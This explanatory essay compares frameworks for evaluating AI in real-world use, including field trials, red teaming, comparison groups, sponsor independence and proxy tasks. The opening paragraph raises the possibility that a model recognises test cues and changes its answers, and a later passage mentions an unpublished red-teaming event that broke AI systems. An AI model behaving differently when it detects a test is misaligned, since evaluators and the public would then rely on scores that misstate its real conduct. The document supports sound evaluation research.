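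An evaluator can send a model the same request hundreds of times from a fresh start, changing only the cue that suggests a test. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember the questions they have answered. If the model's responses differ with and without the cue, the evaluator knows that the score depends on the cue and can publish both scores. If they don't, the model may be insensitive to the cue, or it may have recognized the test in both versions.

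## Frameworks that combine these tools for AI

Since 2024, several groups have tried to combine theories of change, field studies and trials into a standard practice for evaluating AI, but they have published far more plans than results.

### Effects beyond the model's answer

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. If an AI model drafts a hospital's discharge letters, the letters are a first-order effect. If doctors then stop checking patients' records because the letters are usually right, that is a second-order effect. A change in how medical schools train doctors would be a third-order effect.

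The paper assigns benchmarks to the first order and program evaluation to the second and third, although program evaluators also need first-order data to avoid a black-box evaluation. Its sample questions for program evaluators include whether AI assistants improve the quality of work and how productivity gains from AI will transform different kinds of jobs. Evaluators can answer the first question by comparing employees with and without an assistant. The second question is much harder because nobody can observe a whole economy without AI.

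Schwartz and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, then using red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn how often they occur in regular use. In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks and report what they did with its answers. If a red team needs an hour to get a chatbot to recommend a dangerous diet, a field test could show whether this happens to one ordinary user in 50 or one in 5,000.

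One of the paper's instructions, to estimate what would happen without the evaluation effort, could mislead evaluators. That is the right counterfactual for deciding whether an evaluation was worth doing, but to judge an AI tutor, evaluators need to know what students would have learned without the tutor.

### From a worry to a measurement

Evaluators first have to decide which effects to look for. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* proposes that evaluators ask the people who will use, manage or live with a system what matters to them, then turn the answers into things that can be observed. The evaluators record the results in a "context brief", which also covers who makes each decision, what pressures staff are under and what nobody yet knows.

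The paper's hypothetical case is a rail operator with 1,000 employees that plans to use AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The unknowns in its brief include how often hiring staff override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides. Asking this early would give the operator time to add a log before launch if the software doesn't have one, because the operator can't reconstruct the missing data afterward.

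Evaluators next give each concern a name, which can lose information. A manager at the rail operator asks whether the tool is creating rework for staff or saving time, and the paper labels this concern "productivity". The manager's question is closer to a measurement than the label is. A tool could raise productivity, counted as applications processed per day, while creating more rework. Evaluators should therefore keep the original question beside the label.

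*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) has six stages, beginning with context specification. The stages' initials form the framework's name, and evaluators end each stage with a document they use in the next. The paper's example is a school system worried about teachers and students relying too much on a chatbot.

| Stage | What evaluators do in the school example | What they hand on |
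|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask school leaders, teachers and communities about their concerns, and define "over-reliance" as deferring to the chatbot instead of using one's own judgment | Context brief |
| Identify | Decide what would count as evidence, such as a change in how teachers review material, and design the tests | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run trials with teachers who differ in school, seniority and experience with AI | Evaluation execution plan, with transcripts and other records |
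| Compare | Score how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against what students should learn, and compare this with quiz results | Findings report |
| Learn | Discuss the findings with the schools in plain language | Insights brief |
| Extend | Monitor districts, schools, classrooms and individuals | Monitoring plan, whose findings lead to a new context brief |

This documentation lets a reader trace any final score back to the concern behind it, which few benchmarks allow, but it doesn't guarantee that the score measures that concern. Suppose teachers check 90 percent of the chatbot's quizzes in September and 50 percent in March. The drop could reflect growing over-reliance, or it may be a sensible use of their time if they found mistakes in one quiz in five in September and one in a hundred by March. A better measure would be how many faulty quizzes reach students.

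To find out whether the chatbot affects learning, evaluators would also need to study classes that don't use it. Schwartz and colleagues list comparison groups among the design choices for the second stage, but their school example doesn't include one. The example is an illustration, and nobody has run the six stages in a school.

### Panels of users and scripted runs

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to run such evaluations centrally for many organizations. Its white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, is built around "user entropy", a term coined by co-author Gabriella Waters. User entropy is the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work. The white paper distinguishes it from randomness in the model's own answers. FRAME wants to measure user entropy, which developers usually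 try to remove from their tests.

The white paper gives no formula for separating the two, but an evaluator can do so by sending each person's message many times. Suppose ten people describe the same billing problem to a chatbot in their own words. The evaluator sends each message 100 times, and the chatbot solves the problem in 70 percent of all runs. If every message succeeds about 70 times, the wording makes no difference. If five messages succeed 95 times each and the other five 45 times each, it matters a great deal. In that case, the variance of the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) splits into two parts:

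0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 = 0.0625 + 0.1475

The variance between messages is 0.0625 (0.25²) and the average variance within them is 0.1475, so wording accounts for about 30 percent of the total. The company could reduce that share by having the chatbot ask for details that people tend to leave out. But the evaluator has to observe people to learn what they do with the answer.

FRAME would use a "testing sandbox", where panels of remote participants use commercial AI products for realistic tasks. Participants would note where they got confused, gave up or switched tools, while software records their steps. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios without people. FRAME would then score both sets of sessions in two ways, with rubrics grounded in human observation and with an AI judge that applies the same rubrics.

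This produces four sets of scores, which evaluators should compare one difference at a time. Suppose human scorers rate 85 percent of the scripted sessions and 60 percent of the panel sessions as successful, a gap of 25 points. If the AI judge's figures are 87 and 75 percent, the gap is only 12 points. A company that used only the AI judge would miss about half of the difference that real users make.

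A "metrics hub" would turn the scores into six groups of indicators: how much people use a system, how they interact with it, how well it serves different groups, signs of risk, value to the organization, and effects on culture and society. FRAME would publish some headline figures and offer sponsors more detailed ones.

Neither kind of session provides the control group that an outcome evaluation needs, which is a group of people working without the model. Scripted sessions only show what the model does when no people are involved. The white paper mentions quasi-experimental designs but doesn't describe one for the sandbox. Since FRAME already plans to recruit large panels, it could ask a randomly chosen part of each panel to do the tasks without AI.

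### A government trial of fraud detection

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) treats a comparison group as central and tells evaluators to consider a randomized trial first, because a department can control who gets access to a digital tool and when. If everyone already has access, evaluators can randomly choose who receives training or encouragement to use the tool, and then adjust the result for partial use.

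In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a department offers grants to people who invest in reducing their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI system flags applications that may be fraudulent, and grant officers decide whether to reject them. Evaluators randomly give some officers access to the system. Each group of officers handles about 20,000 applications. Those with the system reject 10 percent and those without it reject 5 percent, a difference of about 1,000 rejections.

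The evaluators can't observe which rejections were correct, so they look at appeals. The share of rejected applications that officers later approve on appeal is the same in both groups. The guidance concludes from this that the extra rejections did not increase the number of legitimate applications rejected.

That conclusion is wrong. Suppose 4 percent of rejected applicants in each group win an appeal. That makes 40 successful appeals out of 1,000 rejections without the AI system and 80 out of 2,000 with it, so the number of people wrongly rejected has doubled. If only one in four wrongly rejected people appeals, and all who appeal win, the true increase is 160 wrongful rejections. The other 840 extra rejections would still be correct, and the system might be worth having. But the department needs to weigh those 840 correct rejections against the 160 wrongful ones, and the guidance's reading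 of the appeals implies that there is no such tradeoff. Specialists could check the estimate by re-examining a random sample of rejected applications without knowing which officers had used the system.

### When to move to field studies

The guidance does not cover technical testing but advises departments to begin with it. After these tests, a department tries the system with a small group of staff, then in a larger pilot, and then everywhere, with an evaluation at each stage to decide whether to go further. Evaluators can randomize as early as the pilot, and they may lose the chance if they wait. In another of the guidance's hypothetical cases, the health service has already given every general practice in England an AI tool for patients with chronic lung disease. A randomized trial is no longer possible, and nobody collected baseline data, so the evaluators have to rely on routine records.

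A framework from the Agency Fund, developed with researchers in international development, uses results rather than roll-out stages to decide when to move on. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, describe four levels:

1. **Model:** Does the AI behave as its developers want?
2. **Product:** Do people use it, and do they come back?
3. **User:** Does it change what they think, feel or do?
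4. **Impact:** Does it improve health, income, learning or another final outcome?

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets minimum requirements for evaluating the model, the product, its users and its impact. For the model, a team needs 30 to 50 sample interactions with ideal responses, a pass mark for each measure and at least one measure of safety. For the product, the team counts how many people use it once and how many return. For users, the team needs a measure of behavior, a short self-report and an early warning sign of harm. An impact evaluation needs a comparison group, data on costs and either a frozen version of the product or a small number of versions. The playbook advises funders not to demand an impact evaluation too early, since a product that gives bad answers or that nobody uses is unlikely to improve anyone's life.

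The other frameworks set no pass mark. CIRCLE and FRAME combine automated tests with studies of people, run in parallel. In context specification, evaluators choose a method based on the suspected cause of a problem. If staff might rely too heavily on a ranking because they are short of time, evaluators have to observe them at work, however well the model does in the laboratory.

Pass marks can save money. If a funder supports 20 AI tutors, the first three levels cost $50,000 per tutor, and a trial costs $500,000, then taking all 20 through the first three levels and running trials of only the five that pass would cost $3.5 million, compared with $10 million for 20 trials. But the saving is worthwhile only if results at the early levels predict results at the last one. Penda Health's AI Consult, for example, improved clinicians' treatment plans without a measurable benefit to patients' health.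 The Center for Global Development accepts that no single early measure reliably predicts long-term outcomes and suggests combining several into an index.

The pass marks are weak tests of safety. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 50 sample questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 6 percent, by the rule of three. The playbook also recommends red teaming, but a team that stops at the minimum could easily miss a serious problem.

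The other weakness is that the second level rewards frequent use. A farmer who consults an advice service every day probably finds it useful, but a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every day may be coming to harm. Some good safeguards, such as an offer of help during a crisis, are also rarely used. To evaluate safety, developers should start measuring harm in the first pilot, even if they save the full trial for later.

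### What evaluators have run

The fullest public example of the four levels is FarmerChat, an advice service from the nonprofit Digital Green with about 1.6 million users in six countries. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports its progress:

- **Model:** On one test of crop advice, further training raised the share of correct information the model retrieved from 0.26 to above 0.5.
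- **Product:** Dropping a lengthy registration form raised the rate of completed sign-ups by 21 percent. In one partnership with a telephone company, queries rose by 31 percent when users no longer had to pay for data.
- **User:** In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice.
- **Impact:** Randomized trials are under way.

These figures helped Digital Green improve the service, but they don't show whether farmers are better off. Some of the seven in ten might have taken the same action without FarmerChat, and acting on advice helps only if the advice is right. Digital Green's chief executive also co-wrote the account. The service reached more than a million farmers before any trial had shown whether it raises their incomes or harvests. The trials can still randomly assign farmers who haven't joined.

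A completed trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo tested Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays. According to Abrol and colleagues, students who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with teachers and scored higher on national writing tests. The state then expanded the platform to all its schools. The trial shows that AI feedback can improve a final outcome, but it didn't test whether working through four levels leads to better products. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* describes completed studies of AI in social programs as scarce.

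The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to carrying out the methods in *Reality Check* in full. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications. NIST evaluated them with model testing, red teaming and field testing in three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. NIST (2025) concluded that these tests can produce both expert ratings and testers' impressions, and that evaluators can combine the two in one summary. The pilot shows that the procedure is workable, but evaluators would need to follow the applications after release to find out whether the scores predict harm in ordinary use. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

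In November 2026, Virginia State University's *FRAME* page described the sandbox and metrics hub but listed no completed trials.

| Framework | Purpose | Tools it uses | Safety or usefulness | Who pays | What has been run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | Argue for studying AI's wider effects | Theory of change, randomized field tests | Both | Undecided; proposes shared testing hubs | Nothing; it is a position paper |
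| CIRCLE, with context specification | Turn local concerns into measurements | Theory of change, some outcome evaluation | Both | Organizations that use it | Two hypothetical examples |
| FRAME | Compare AI products in realistic use | Process data, realist ideas; outcome evaluation planned | Mainly usefulness, with one group of risk indicators | Sponsors | No published trials |
| NIST's ARIA | Assess risks and impacts of applications | Field tests alongside model tests and red teaming | Mainly safety | US government | Pilot with seven applications |
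| UK guidance | Estimate the effect of AI in public services | Theory of change, outcome evaluation, realist evaluation | Mainly usefulness, with unintended harm | Government departments | Four hypothetical examples |
| Four levels | Decide which products deserve a trial | Theory of change, process and outcome evaluation, some fidelity checks | Mainly usefulness, with safety checks | Nonprofits and their funders | First three levels for FarmerChat; its trials continue |

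The frameworks give the least attention to fidelity, which is whether people carry out a safeguard as its designers intended. The four-level playbook comes closest to covering it, because it tracks use and recommends version control and process evaluations. None of the frameworks explains how to score fidelity, so a company would have to add its own scoring method.

### Cost and delay

Schwartz and colleagues concede that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing. It requires specialists from several fields, and many organizations couldn't sustain it alone. FRAME addresses this by sharing the cost of panels among many sponsors.

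Organizations can also share test materials. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked experts in financial services how they use AI and expanded six of their answers into 107 detailed test scenarios. An AI model drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed them at three points. A bank that wants to evaluate an AI tool for its call center could start from these scenarios instead of writing its own from scratch. However, the more organizations a scenario has to suit, the less it will resemble the work at any one of them, and the reason for moving beyond benchmarks was to capture that local detail.

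Some of these researchers hope to save more time with simulated users. FRAME plans to base its simulations on records of what panelists did, which should make them more realistic than simulations based on guesswork. Evaluators would still need to check the simulations against new participants. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did far better than real ones. People may also change how they use AI as models improve, so older records may not describe current users.

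### Sponsors and independence

FRAME sells sponsorships and licenses to use its detailed data. *Real-World AI Evaluation* promises a "strict firewall" under which sponsors can fund studies and pose questions, but methods, analysis and publication follow the university's policies. This protects a study once it has begun, but a sponsor can still avoid unfavorable results by choosing a harmless task or an expert panel, or by never commissioning the study.

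The white paper also says that Civitaas Insights manages FRAME. Both of its authors list an affiliation with Civitaas and hold leading roles at FRAME. Reva Schwartz, FRAME's director, also co-wrote *Reality Check*, *CIRCLE* and the paper on context specification, so the four works should count as one research program and not as independent support for the same ideas. A forum that depends on sponsors has a reason to keep them satisfied, though this doesn't show that sponsors have influenced anything.

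Other funding arrangements have similar problems. The UK guidance advises evaluators to work closely with the team that built the system, and in one hypothetical case that team helps with the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. Working this closely helps improve a pilot quickly but is a poor way to judge it. The Center for Global Development prefers independent outside evaluators for impact studies. The four levels grew out of an accelerator for nonprofits that the Agency Fund runs in collaboration with OpenAI, which benefits when nonprofits build products on its models.

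Public funding doesn't guarantee publication either. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day red-teaming event in NIST's ARIA program where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure.

Whoever pays, evaluators could register their studies publicly before collecting data, so that readers would notice if a result never appeared.

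### Tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot or to plan an attack, so several of these frameworks rely on proxy tasks, harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. For example, asking a chatbot to discuss a television series without revealing the ending is somewhat like asking it to discuss biology without revealing how to make a pathogen.

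*Real-World AI Evaluation* warns that an unvalidated proxy can mislead, for example when evaluators treat a pass on a safety filter as proof of safe behavior. One way to validate a proxy is to run several systems on both the harmless proxy task and a confidential test with dangerous questions, then compare the rankings. Five systems would rank in the same order on both tests by chance only once in 120 tries. A match would support using the proxy to compare similar systems, though it wouldn't show what score is safe enough.

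Proxies for people and workplaces are harder to validate. FRAME plans to protect companies' private data by recreating their workflows in its sandbox, with specialized panels such as qualified nurses. Nurses on a panel know the work but don't have patients waiting. If nurses accept bad advice mainly because they are rushed, the sandbox could make a dangerous system look safe. Evaluators could add time pressure and interruptions, then check a sample of the results against observations on a real ward.

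Attackers are even harder to imitate because they may keep trying for months, whereas someone who wants a chatbot's help with a plot twist may stop after ten minutes. Skilled, paid red teams can make up part of the difference. But these frameworks are mostly designed for studying people who want a system to work, so they offer little help to a developer that wants to know how long its safeguards would hold off a determined attacker.
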